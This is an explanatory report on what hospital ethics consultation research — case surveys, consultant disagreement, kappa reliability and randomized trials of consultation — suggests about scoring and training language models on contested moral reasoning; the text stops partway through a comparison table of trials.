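# What hospital ethics consultation teaches about evaluating AI moral reasoning

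## What hospital ethics consultants do, and what it means to reward reasoning

Ethics consultation is a hospital service in which ethics consultants, working alone, in a team or on a committee, help staff, patients and families with ethical questions about care. Typical questions are whether to continue life support, who may decide for a patient who cannot, and what to do when a patient refuses treatment the doctors think is necessary.

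A case is settled when nearly all informed experts recommend the same course, and contested when experts who have considered the same facts still recommend different ones. Hospitals have had to judge the quality of advice on contested cases without an agreed answer to check it against. AI developers now have a similar problem, because people bring moral questions to language models, and developers want to score the reasoning in the replies and train models to reason better.

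### Who asks and who answers

Hospital ethics consultation in the United States grew mainly out of a 1976 court case, *In Re Quinlan*. Karen Quinlan lay in a coma on a respirator, and her father Joseph asked for authority to have it stopped. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in his favour and set out a procedure. If her guardian and family agreed, and her physicians concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", the physicians were to consult the hospital's ethics committee. If the committee agreed about her prospects, the physicians could withdraw life support without civil or criminal liability. The judges took the idea from an article by a pediatrician, Karen Teel, who reported that many hospitals already had such committees. They favoured sharing responsibility for such decisions and thought that asking a court to confirm each one would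 be "impossibly cumbersome".

The question that the court gave the committee was a medical one. Whether a patient will wake has a right answer, even if doctors sometimes get it wrong. Consultants today mostly handle another kind of question. The 2024 review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, describes their work as resolving "uncertainty or conflict regarding value-laden concerns" in the care of a particular patient. (The society has since published the finished edition as *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*.)

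Accreditation helped the service spread. By 1992 the body that accredits American hospitals required them to have some mechanism for considering ethical issues in patient care, according to the 1997 background report to *Ethics Consultations*, an opinion in the American Medical Association's (AMA's) code of ethics. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and estimated that 86.3% had an ethics consultation service. They estimated that services nationwide handled about 68,000 case consultations a year, with a median of three per service.

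In about two thirds of hospitals, a small team usually handles ethics consultations. The rest usually rely on individual consultants or full committees. The ASBH draft no longer supports using full committees for individual cases. Physicians and nurses each make up roughly a quarter of consultants, and only 8% of consultants have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. Fox and colleagues also found that 19.1% of hospitals had a formal process for evaluating the service, down from 28.0% in the previous survey, from 2000.

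Every hospital in the survey allowed anyone involved in a case to request a consultation, but doctors make most of the requests, at least where researchers have counted. In *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021) reviewed 243 consultations held at a German university hospital between 2008 and 2019. Physicians requested 81.1% of them, relatives 9.5% and nurses 4.9%, and one request came from a patient.

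A consultation usually produces one or more conversations and a note in the patient's record. In the American survey, the record contained a detailed description or analysis in about half of cases and nothing about the consultation in about a fifth. Under the AMA opinion, consultants are advisors and educators whose recommendations nobody has to accept, but physicians who decline to follow one should explain why.

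### Facilitation and recommendation

In an invented case, which this report calls the directive case, a patient is permanently unconscious. While she could still decide for herself, she signed a directive asking her doctors to stop treatment if she were ever in that condition. Her family wants the treatment to continue.

A consultant can respond by facilitating, which means helping the people involved reach their own decision within ethical and legal bounds. ASBH treats this as the standard approach. In the directive case, the consultant would read the chart and the directive, confirm the prognosis with the treating physicians, and ask whether the patient later said anything that changes what she signed. The consultant would then meet the family and find out why they object. They may doubt the prognosis, they may believe she did not understand the form she signed, or their religion may forbid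 them to agree. Each reason calls for a different conversation. The consultant would also explain that relatives who speak for a patient should try to report what she would choose, which may differ from what they want for her.

In a recommendation, the consultant goes further and says what they think should happen. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish recommendations about content, such as withholding resuscitation, from recommendations about process, such as contacting an absent child who may know the patient's wishes. Facilitation allows both. According to the ASBH draft, process recommendations are the most common. Under the draft, consultants should also advise against any unethical course and, in the simple cases where only one proposed course is justifiable, explain why the others are not. Where several courses are acceptable, the draft advises caution about backing one, because the choice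 should then follow the patient's values and the clinicians' medical judgment, and consultants should not impose their own values.

When talks fail, the draft's fallback is to ask who the ethically appropriate decision-maker is. This often settles the disagreement, but it may not in the directive case. A surrogate generally has the legal authority to speak for an unconscious patient, and the surrogate may be one of the relatives who oppose the directive.

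Consultants have argued for years about whether they should recommend a course of action. Supporters point out that other hospital specialists make recommendations when consulted, and that the aim is a good result for the patient. Critics doubt that any expertise entitles a consultant to tell others what is right, and add that in a conflict a recommendation can mark one side as the loser. On average, the American services recommended a single best course in 46.3% of cases, described a range of acceptable courses in 49.6%, and made no specific recommendation in the rest.

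At the German hospital, 55.5% of consultations ended in a recommendation, always because someone had asked for one. The share was 61.9% when a physician had requested the consultation and 26.2% when anyone else had. It was 72.1% when no relatives attended and 47.2% when they did. These figures come from one hospital, and the study's design cannot show what caused the differences. Still, whether a consultation ended in a recommendation varied with who requested it and whether relatives attended, so the absence of a verdict is weak evidence of a poor consultation. About half of the American cases had no verdict, so an evaluator who scored only verdicts could not assess them.

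### Structure, process and outcome

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005, a reprint of a 1966 paper) divides what an evaluator can assess into structure, process and outcome, and health services still use this division. Structure is the setting in which care takes place, including facilities, staff qualifications and organisation. Process is the care itself, such as whether the doctor took a full history and had grounds for the diagnosis. Outcome is what happened to the patient.

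For an ethics service, structure includes whether its members meet competency standards and have paid time for the work. Process includes whether the consultant read the record, met the family, and followed a set procedure such as the CASES approach of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A rule about how to handle a question, whatever the conclusion, is a process standard. Outcomes include days of treatment, agreement reached, and satisfaction.

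Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of medical care but gave reasons for caution. Outcomes are affected by many things besides care, may take years to appear, and do not show which part of the care went wrong. He also noted that in some circumstances people can dispute whether a longer life is evidence of good care. That dispute is central to the directive case. If the doctors stop treatment, the patient dies, which may be what she asked for. If the consultant sets the directive aside, the family may be more satisfied, but that would not make the advice good.

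According to the ASBH draft, good outcome measures are hard to find because they must be both measurable and meaningful. The fit between a patient's values and her treatment is meaningful but hard to measure, while the cost of care is easy to measure but regarded by few people in the field as a meaningful result of ethics work.

Medicine often handles such problems by measuring process. The draft's example is pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which is now so rare in good intensive care units that case counts are little help in judging any one unit. Hospitals therefore also count how often nurses carry out a bundle of preventive steps, such as raising the head of the bed. This works because research has connected the bundle with fewer infections. The draft states that ethics consultation, by contrast, has not established outcomes that are both meaningful and measurable, and that nobody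 has shown that its standard process steps are associated with better consultations.

Process standards in ethics therefore rest mainly on professional agreement. Donabedian noted that standards based on expert opinion are only as valid as the agreement behind them, and that judgments of quality become ambiguous when equally legitimate authorities differ. Consultants disagree about cases much like the directive case. They may agree more readily on the process for handling one, for instance that somebody should read the directive and talk to the family. Most attempts to measure quality in the field have relied on that kind of agreement.

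### Rewarding an answer and rewarding the reasoning

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first fit the model to a large body of writing. Many then train it further by reward. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many rounds, the model produces more of whatever the procedure scores highly, whether or not the developers intended it.

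The simplest scoring procedure, an outcome-based reward, depends only on the final answer. It suits mathematics well. If the problem is to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a short program can check whether the model answered 2 and 3. Many current models also write a thinking trace, which is working that comes before the answer. If the trace wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x − 6) but the response still ended with 2 and 3, an outcome-based reward would give it full marks.

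A process-based reward scores a model's reasoning, either alongside its answer or instead of it. In the example, it would penalise the incorrect factoring, which anyone can detect by multiplying out the brackets to get x² − 7x + 6. Mathematics suits this approach because fixed rules determine whether one line follows from another. A proof checker can automatically test every line of a proof written in a formal language. Developers can also test the process score itself by checking whether solutions whose steps score highly reach correct answers more often. The same kind of evidence justifies counting preventive steps in intensive care.

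If a model were given the directive case, an outcome-based reward would need an answer key with "stop" or "continue" in it, and whoever wrote the key would have decided the dispute in advance. The model could then receive more reward for a poor argument for the approved answer than for a careful argument for the other one.

With a process-based reward, the grader does not have to say which verdict is right, but can check only some of the steps. A grader can verify that the response describes the directive accurately, states the relevant law correctly and does not contradict itself. A grader cannot verify in the same way how much weight the response gives a signed directive against a family's account of what the patient came to want, because no rule of inference settles that. Someone also has to decide which considerations a good response must raise. That is a value judgment, though people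 who reach opposite verdicts might agree on it.

The usual tool for the job is a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores a piece of reasoning. A small invented rubric for the directive case might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Considers what the directive covers and whether it applies now | 3 |
| Separates what the family wants from what the patient would choose | 3 |
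| Asks why the family objects | 2 |
| Gives reasons for its recommendation, or for making none | 2 |

The score is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight available. Training requires far more scores than human experts could supply, so developers commonly use a judge model, a second language model that checks whether a response meets each criterion.

A response that never examines the directive can still earn 7 out of 10 on this rubric, even though it has missed the fact that decides the case. Donabedian long ago described the same problem with numerical scores for medical care, where care that is good in most of its parts can be disastrous as a whole because of a single vital error. He also found the weights arbitrary. One team of auditors gave therapy 9 points out of 107, while another gave treatment and follow-up 30 out of 100, and he thought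 equally persuasive arguments could support either scheme.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

A score's usefulness depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same score. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, any two people who count the words in a consultation note will get the same number, but the ASBH draft points out that there is no evidence that longer notes are associated with better consultations.

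Efforts to raise reliability can lower validity. The usual method is to write more detailed criteria, which leave raters less room to differ. Donabedian describes a group of medical auditors who refused to use such criteria because they thought patients vary too much for a rigid list. They wanted the freedom that a competent physician has at the bedside. Their objection is at least as strong in ethics, where a consideration that decides one case can be irrelevant in the next.

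The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. It flatters them, because raters who guessed would agree some of the time. The statistic kappa subtracts that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned passes and fails at random, in the same proportions as their actual ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

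The auditors who objected to detailed criteria had two judges sort cases of medical care into two classes, and the judges at first agreed on 78% of them. If each judge had called half of the cases optimal, they would have agreed by chance 50% of the time, and kappa would be (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.56. If each had called 80% optimal, chance agreement would rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa would fall to about 0.31. The same 78% agreement can therefore reflect quite different levels of reliability, and kappa tends to look poor when nearly every case falls into one class.

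Kappa also doesn't show why raters disagree. If two experts score responses to the directive case and their kappa is low, one may have read carelessly or the criteria may be vague, and better instructions would help. Or both may have read carefully but hold different views about what a family may ask on behalf of an unconscious patient. Clearer wording would not remove that disagreement, and a rubric that forced their scores to match would hide it.

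## The same case put to many consultants

The most direct way to find out whether ethics consultants agree is to give many of them the same case. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a survey of this kind in 1993, and Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) followed it up in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*. The researchers surveyed people attending the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, with a sample of 154 and a response rate of 77%. Of those who answered, 81% sat on ethics committees and 62% were ethics consultants.

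### Seven versions of one patient

All seven of the survey's short written cases involved a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Neurologists define a vegetative state as "complete unawareness of the self and the environment" in someone who still has cycles of sleep and waking, according to the In Focus bulletin *Caring for Patients in Persistent Vegetative State (PVS)* (2005), from the ethics centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The cases differed in the patient's advance directive and the family's wishes. For each case, respondents made a recommendation about life-prolonging treatment.

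Respondents generally agreed on only one of the seven vignettes. When the directive and the family both favoured stopping treatment, 93% recommended stopping all of it. Answers to the other six varied considerably. The patient's wishes influenced the recommendations, but no respondent followed the directive every time. The answers also depended on family wishes, legal constraints, concern about allocating resources, and the respondents' own preferences about life-prolonging treatment in a vegetative state.

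The 93% may be weak evidence of how the respondents reasoned. In that vignette, consultants would recommend stopping whether they always follow the directive, always defer to the family, or worry mainly about the cost of care. They would disagree in the directive case, where the patient asked for treatment to stop but her family wants it to continue.

The consultant's personal preference is the hardest of these influences to defend. A consultant can argue that the family's wishes, the law or the needs of other patients bear on the decision. But what the consultant would want in the patient's place is poor evidence of what the patient wanted, especially if she left a directive. If nobody knows her wishes, a consultant might guess what most people would choose from their own preference, but consultants with different preferences would guess differently.

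The researchers also looked for a published standard to judge the answers against. They found the guidelines they examined generally too equivocal for this, and concluded that the field needed to clarify its standards.

A vignette leaves out much of what a consultant does. Respondents could not ask the family why they objected, and some may have filled the gaps in the story with different assumptions. More than a third of the respondents were not consultants. The survey is also over 30 years old, and by 2005 In Focus referred to a "long-standing ethical and legal consensus" on withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from patients in this condition. That consensus is compatible with the survey's results, because people can agree that stopping treatment is permissible and still disagree about whether to recommend it when the family objects.

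### Committees discussing a written case

A questionnaire records an answer but not how the respondent reached it. In a pilot study published in 2009, Norwegian researchers watched nine hospital ethics committees discuss the same written case, then interviewed each committee as a group. The discussions covered the ethical problems, the medical facts and their uncertainty, the law, the views of the patient and relatives, and the possible courses of action. The content and conclusions varied between committees, apparently depending on the members' interpretations, experience and knowledge. Committees sometimes neglected important aspects of the case.

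Discussions tended to become more systematic and transparent when a committee used a set procedure and a blackboard. Førde and Pedersen (2011) set out one such procedure in *CME model*. A committee defines the ethical problem and describes the facts and the people involved. It then identifies the values, principles and laws at stake, discusses possible solutions, and ends with a conclusion, follow-up and evaluation. Førde and Pedersen's (2012) manual for Norwegian committees emphasised structure and routines but left room for flexible solutions.

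The pilot's evidence for set procedures is modest. It came from observing a few committees, and those that used a procedure may already have been better organised. The procedures were also linked to more orderly and open discussion, which need not bring committees closer to the same answer.

Two of the same researchers also sent a written end-of-life case to every ethics committee in Norway, asking each to handle it as a real case and write a report. Most committees approached it systematically, and all stressed good communication with the next of kin. Their conclusions still varied. They interpreted the medical facts and dealt with the patient's possible suffering differently, and some did not know the law well enough. Differences in how much weight committees gave to possible suffering may not be mistakes in the way that legal errors are.

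Some apparent disagreements come from differences in information. In *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan*, a consultation team and the clinicians who asked for its advice judged the same cases differently, and for different reasons. The clinicians were anonymous, so the team could not ask them for more details. Such a disagreement does not make a case contested, because the two sides have not considered the same facts.

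### What consultants cite

Consultants might agree more often if they relied on the same authorities. Under American professional standards, their recommendations should align with scholarly literature, statements from professional societies, law and policy. In *On What Grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter (2025) asked a convenience sample of 95 consultants and educators which references they used. The respondents named 451 references, 315 of them unique, with minimal overlap even on the same topic. The journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, who interviewed Turner about the survey, reports that each of the 315 was named by only one respondent.

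Consultants can agree even when their references rarely overlap. Two of them can cite different textbooks for the same rule, and Turner told Kusterbeck that this was the case for the standards on surrogate decisions. On potentially inappropriate treatment, the different references did reflect a disagreement. Two of the references that respondents cited most often were professional society statements on that topic, and they define it differently. The Society of Critical Care Medicine issued one with four other societies in 2015, and its ethics committee issued the other in 2016. Consultants can use the two statements to support different recommendations about withdrawing treatment from the same patient.

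An evaluator who checked only whether a recommendation rested on a respected source would pass both. Turner does not think such conflicts are necessarily a problem, as long as consultants are open about why they disagree. References in the patient's record would help readers trace the disagreement, but only 52.6% of respondents said they included any in their notes, while 16.8% said they never did and the rest did not answer.

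### Settled and contested cases

The field does have accepted answers to some questions. For example, Turner said that parents cannot refuse treatment their sick child needs immediately to live, and that a patient with decision-making capacity may refuse life-sustaining treatment she finds excessively burdensome. Turner said the field is divided over normothermic regional perfusion, a technique that preserves a donor's organs by restarting blood flow to them inside the body after the donor's heart has stopped.

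Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, lists ten norms that secular bioethics treats as established, including that surrogates must follow the patient's known wishes and that physicians need not provide futile or inappropriate treatment, even if the family requests it. Shea thinks norms like these almost always settle the ethical question, while Turner thinks reasonable ethicists can disagree in most cases.

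Much of the difference probably arises in applying general norms to particular cases. The norm about known wishes appears to settle the directive case, yet no respondent in the 1993 survey followed the directive in every vignette. The norm about futile treatment cannot settle a case until people agree on which treatments are futile or inappropriate, and the two society statements define those terms differently. In 2008, the ethicist Susan Rubin told the President's Council on Bioethics that there was a fairly broad consensus on respecting a capable patient's refusal of treatment, or a surrogate's refusal on the patient's behalf. She contrasted this with newer cases in which families demanded treatment that doctors considered futile.

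A case can be settled even if a few people dissent. In law and ethics, the prevailing view is that the earlier wishes of a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness should largely determine whether treatment continues. BioEdge's *Is it ever ethical to withdraw treatment from patients* describes an Oxford law professor's dissenting view that withdrawing treatment from these patients is never ethical. Any exact cut-off for agreement is a judgment call. A case with 93% agreement looks settled and one with 60% does not, but one with 80% could be classed either way.

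*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among physicians rather than ethics consultants. In 50 clinical dilemmas, 25 US-based physicians each chose between two courses of action. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.244. In 24 of the cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. The median level of disagreement corresponds to a split of 18 to 7.

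The researchers had chosen cases likely to divide people. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, checking whether each was clinically plausible and forced a meaningful trade-off between values, and rejected 60. The low kappa shows that physicians who read identical facts can still disagree, but because the cases were selected this way, it does not measure how often doctors disagree on a hospital ward.

### Mistakes, defensible differences and vague standards

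Consultants may disagree about the same case because some of them made a mistake, because the case has several defensible answers, or because the standards are too vague to apply. All three can be true of one case. Training can correct mistakes, and a professional society can rewrite a vague standard, but a defensible difference may need no correction.

The Norwegian committees that knew too little law are part of the evidence for mistakes, and the equivocal guidelines in the 1993 survey are evidence of vague standards. Defensible differences are harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to show that people still disagree once the mistakes are corrected and the standards are clear.

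An experiment could help separate the explanations. Suppose 40 consultants consider the directive case, and 24 would stop treatment while 16 would continue it. The researchers ask them again a month later. If many change their answers but can't give a new reason, part of the original split was noise. The researchers then give everyone the relevant law and a clear account of the prognosis. If only 5 consultants now want to continue, mistakes about law or medicine probably explain much of the disagreement.

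Next, the researchers replace a vague guideline with a precise one. If the answers converge, the old wording may have caused some of the disagreement. But some consultants may only be obeying the new guideline, so the researchers should ask separately what it requires and what the consultant thinks is right. A consultant who answers "stop" to one question and "continue" to the other is following the guideline without agreeing with it.

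Discussion is another way to distinguish real differences of judgment from mistakes. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) is a set of medical ethics questions for assessing language models, with a list of points that good answers should contain. Expert reviewers disagreed about 274 of the 6,692 points, and a panel discussion resolved 68.2% of these disagreements. Talking it through would often have been enough when a reviewer had overlooked or misread something. The roughly 87 disagreements that remained are more likely to be real differences of judgment. All these disagreements were about what an answer should mention, which is easier to agree on than a verdict. People can also agree in a discussion because they defer to a senior colleague, so a private vote afterwards would help.

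Researchers can also look for patterns in one person's answers across many cases. Chandak and colleagues labelled each option in their dilemmas as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) each of four values. These were autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For each value they subtracted one option's label from the other's, which gives a difference between −2 and +2. They then estimated how much weight each physician gave to each value, using this model:

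log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of (weight × difference)

If option 1 respects a patient's refusal and option 2 overrides it, the difference on autonomy is 2. A physician who gives autonomy a large weight would then tend to choose option 1, unless the other values strongly favored option 2. Someone who chose at random would show no reliable differences between the weights. For 11 of the 25 physicians, Chandak and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that all four weights were equal. The choices of those 11 followed a pattern, as one would expect if people disagree partly because their priorities differ. Fifty choices each may have been too few to reveal a pattern in the other 14.

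This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the labels are uncertain. Physicians who relabelled the cases agreed with one another only 59% of the time on average, although most disagreements were about whether an option was neutral. Second, a consultant can have a consistent priority that is a bad one, such as always recommending what they would want for themselves.

Research on very premature birth suggests that clinicians' advice can differ for several reasons at once. *Ethical challenges and moral conflicts in periviability prenatal counseling* reviews how clinicians advise parents when a baby may be born at the edge of viability. Within a single hospital, some clinicians focused on the prognosis while others focused on the mother or on suffering, and parents could receive conflicting messages. The review attributes some of the inconsistency to time pressure and unclear institutional expectations,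 which a hospital could address. It also suggests that the lack of standard goals for this counselling may partly reflect deep uncertainty and families' different values.

### A personal view or the field's consensus

A consultant who disagrees with most colleagues has to decide what to tell the staff. In *Which opinion should a clinical ethicist give*, Walter Edinger considers three options. The consultant can give their own opinion, give the widely shared one, or give both and let the physician choose. Edinger recommends giving both, with the arguments for each.

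Suppose the consultant in the directive case would side with the family but knows that most colleagues would follow the directive. The staff may mistake the consultant's personal view for the profession's if that is all they are given, but if they are given only the consensus, they won't hear the reasons the consultant finds stronger. Edinger's solution gives them the most information, but it leaves the physician to choose between two ethical arguments, and the physician may have called the consultant to avoid that choice.

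Professional guidance has become more cautious about consultants' personal views. Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018), in *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, compare two editions of the American *Core Competencies*. The 1998 edition allowed consultants to express personal moral judgments if they justified them and labelled them as personal. The 2011 edition treated recommending one of several justified options as unacceptably authoritarian. Gasparetto and colleagues, however, argue that recommending a course of action is different from deciding on it. They think consultants may disclose their moral convictions, and sometimes must, as long as they make clear that the convictions are their own.

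Saying too little can also deter people from using an ethics service. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests among physicians, advance practice providers*, a staff survey at one academic medical centre, some respondents said they would not call the ethics service again. Their reasons included the variable quality of consultants or their recommendations, and a lack of specific recommendations.

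Shea has a more basic objection to relying on consensus. He thinks consensus reflects what a profession accepts at a given time and place, so a family that asks what is right may learn only what is allowed. This describes the limits of consensus fairly, but it does not show that a consultant's own view is any closer to the truth.

Edinger's advice works best on settled questions, where the consultant can state the accepted view and then explain any dissent. On a contested question, the consultant can say that the field is divided, set out the main arguments, and add a personal view if the staff want one. Consultants should be careful about assuming that their colleagues agree with them, given how widely answers varied in the 1993 survey.

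### Agreement and good reasoning

Suppose three consultants, Adler, Boyd and Chen, receive the directive case with one more piece of evidence. The patient's daughter reports that, a year after signing the directive, her mother said she would want "every chance".

Adler recommends stopping treatment. The directive describes the patient's present condition exactly, and Adler thinks a passing remark may have been about a different kind of illness. Boyd recommends continuing for now. The remark is more recent than the directive, and nobody can reverse the patient's death if the daughter turns out to be right. Chen recommends stopping because the patient signed a directive, and has not considered the remark.

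Adler and Boyd disagree, but both have dealt with the evidence that makes the case difficult. Chen agrees with Adler but has missed that evidence. Agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good reasoning. If most of the field favoured stopping, an evaluator who scored consultants by whether they agreed with the majority would give Chen full marks and Boyd none. Two raters who both rejected Boyd's conclusion might still agree that Boyd reasoned well, because raters can agree about the quality of advice without agreeing with its answer.

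Agreement within a committee has the same weakness. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, a systematic review, notes that consensus is not necessarily valuable in itself, since it may come from a lack of diversity. Majority views also change. Shea cites the standard that patients should be told of medical errors that seriously harmed them, which the 2011 *Core Competencies* described as "relatively newly established." A consultant who urged disclosure before then would have disagreed with the profession, which later adopted that advice.

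Repeated answers from one source are even weaker evidence. Chandak and colleagues also put each of their 50 dilemmas to 12 language models, ten times per model. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. How much a model's answers varied had almost no relation to how divided the physicians were, so a model may give the same verdict ten times on a case that splits physicians evenly.

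Agreement among consultants is most useful on settled cases. If a consultant advised a hospital to let parents refuse emergency surgery that would save their child's life, nearly every colleague would object. An evaluator would then have good reason to look for a missed fact or a legal error, but would still have to read the consultant's reasoning to find it.

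## Judging ethical advice by results and satisfaction

Hospitals usually judge a service by what happens to its patients and what its users think of it, and rarely by whether its specialists agree with one another. Researchers have studied both patient outcomes and user satisfaction for ethics consultation. In four trials, they randomly assigned patients to get a consultation or not, so the groups should otherwise have been alike.

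### A trial in seven hospitals

The largest of these trials appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2003. Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues enrolled 551 adults in the intensive care units of seven American hospitals. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values. In some cases the staff disagreed about whether to continue aggressive treatment or switch to comfort care. In others the staff disagreed with the family, or relatives disputed who should speak for the patient.

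Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, a summary with a doctor's commentary, describes a study in which a computer randomly assigned 278 patients to the offer of an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. If the treating physician agreed to the consultation, a consultant assessed the ethical problem, presented a range of options to the people involved, offered a follow-up meeting and wrote a note in the chart. The researchers did not tell families in the usual-care group about the study, but staff could still request a consultation for those patients.

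77 of the usual-care patients had a consultation, and 67 patients in the other group never had one. The researchers still compared the groups as the computer had assigned them, because regrouping patients by what they received would have undone the randomisation. Such mixing usually makes two groups look more alike, so it is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

The main results are for patients who died before leaving hospital. Those in the consultation group spent a mean of 8.7 days in hospital, compared with 11.6 for those in usual care. They also spent less time in intensive care (6.4 days compared with 7.9) and on a ventilator (6.5 days compared with 8.2). These three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in days of artificial nutrition and hydration was not.

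More patients died in the consultation group, 63% against 58%. The difference was not statistically significant, but Uday Nanavaty, the physician who wrote the commentary, pointed out that it might have been in a larger trial. Some people already feared that ethics consultation was a cover for ending life support, and a real increase in deaths would have strengthened their case.

Extra deaths could also distort the main results. If consultations caused some patients to die early, their short stays would lower the average even if nobody else's treatment changed. But this could explain only part of the drop in mean stay. At the usual-care death rate, about 160 patients in the consultation group would have died, 13 fewer than did. Even if the 13 extra patients had died immediately and the other 160 had stayed as long as patients in usual care, the mean would have fallen from 11.6 days to about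 10.7, while the actual mean was 8.7.

The researchers also interviewed people who had been through a consultation. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a 2019 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reports answers from 108 people on the patients' side, nearly all relatives, and 255 staff. Among relatives, 87% found the consultation helpful and 80% would ask for one again, compared with 92% and 95% of staff. Relatives were also less likely to agree with the decision reached (72% against 81%), and more than a quarter of each group found the process stressful.

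### Whether fewer days of treatment are a good result

Schneiderman and colleagues concluded that consultation had reduced treatment that was probably "nonbeneficial". *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013), another of the four trials, applied the term to life support for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and died before leaving hospital. Under that definition, such a patient's death is enough to classify the treatment as having done no good.

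A shorter period of treatment is an improvement only if stopping was right. Two unconscious patients might both die after a consultant helps their families agree to stop the ventilator. The first had signed a directive refusing life support, and the second had asked to be kept alive as long as possible. Both cases would count equally as successes in the trial, although the second patient was seriously wronged.

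The patient may also have a reason to want a few more days. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who wants to stay on a ventilator until a grandchild is born. The staff might think this a poor use of an intensive care bed, but a good consultation could still end with a recommendation to continue. Nanavaty recalls the mother of a dying young woman asking, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

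The trialists' defence has three parts. They counted days only among patients who died before discharge, so the extra treatment had not enabled anyone in that group to leave hospital. Deaths did not increase significantly. Relatives and staff were generally satisfied and did not feel that the consultant had coerced them into a decision.

These findings make it less likely that consultants were pushing families to give up on patients who would have recovered. They don't answer the objection, because none of them concerns what the patients wanted. The doctors also could not know in advance who would die. The Cochrane reviewers thought some of the treatment probably benefited patients, in the sense that it matched their preferences and values.

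The death rate has the same problem. In most trials a higher rate would look like harm, but ethics consultants are often called in over disputes about limiting treatment, and some patients want to die without intensive care. The Cochrane reviewers suggest that future studies look at end-of-life care together with the patient's documented wishes. Such a study would count stopping treatment as a good result in the directive case, and continuing it as a good result for a patient who had asked for every possible treatment. This would be a better measure than days alone, but it would leave out patients who never recorded their wishes and give no clear answer when a later remark seems to contradict a directive.

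Saving money is even harder to defend as a sign of good advice. In a follow-up to the 2003 trial, researchers estimated that a consultation service would save a hospital $157,380 a year by reducing treatment of patients who died. They put the cost of running the service at about $150,000. The estimated savings would be the same whether or not the patients had wanted the treatment.

### Measuring consensus in Taiwan

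Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, tried to choose an outcome closer to the purpose of consultation. Their trial included 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital. A doctor or nurse had requested an ethics consultation for each patient because of uncertainty or conflict over values. The researchers randomly assigned 33 patients to receive a consultation and 29 to receive usual care, which could include family meetings and help from social workers.

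The researchers recorded how long patients stayed and whether the people involved reached a consensus about the goal of care. There was a consensus in 28 of the 33 cases with a consultation and in 7 of the 29 without one. Taken at face value, this difference is one of the largest effects reported for ethics consultation.

The researchers, however, defined consensus differently in the two groups. In usual care, the patient or family had to agree with the staff on a goal. In the consultation group, somebody only had to follow one of the options the consultant had described as morally acceptable. If a consultant in the directive case listed both stopping and continuing as acceptable, almost any outcome would count as a consensus, even if the family never stopped objecting. This made consensus easier to reach in the consultation group, so the size of the effect is impossible to judge.

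The researchers also relied on staff to report whether there was a consensus, and the staff knew which patients had seen a consultant. In response to this concern, Chen and colleagues said that the staff did not know consensus was one of the outcomes. That makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but a nurse or junior doctor could still have thought a dispute was over when the family had only stopped arguing.

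Lengths of stay are more fairly compared from the start of the conflict, because a consultation could not have affected the time before it. Counted this way, the median stay was 7 days with a consultation and 21 without, a large difference for a trial with so few patients. The medians for the whole hospital stay were 25 days and 70. Subtracting medians gives only a rough guide, but much of that 45-day gap seems to have arisen before the conflict began.

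### Why reviewers could not combine the studies

When several small trials measure the same thing, reviewers can often pool them to get a more precise estimate. The Cochrane reviewers searched more than 9,000 records for controlled studies of ethics consultation in adults and found only the four trials. Between them, the trials used 41 different outcome criteria, and the reviewers could pool only two, the cost of treatment and the number of deaths.

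Time in intensive care is a good example of the difficulty, because all four trials reported it:

| Trial | Patients | What led to a consultation | Effect on time in intensive care | Deaths (consultation / usual care) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 70 | A nurse identified a conflict | Mean 9 days shorter, among patients who died | 60% / 60% |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 551 | A nurse identified a conflict | Mean 1.4 days shorter, among patients who died | 63% / 58% |
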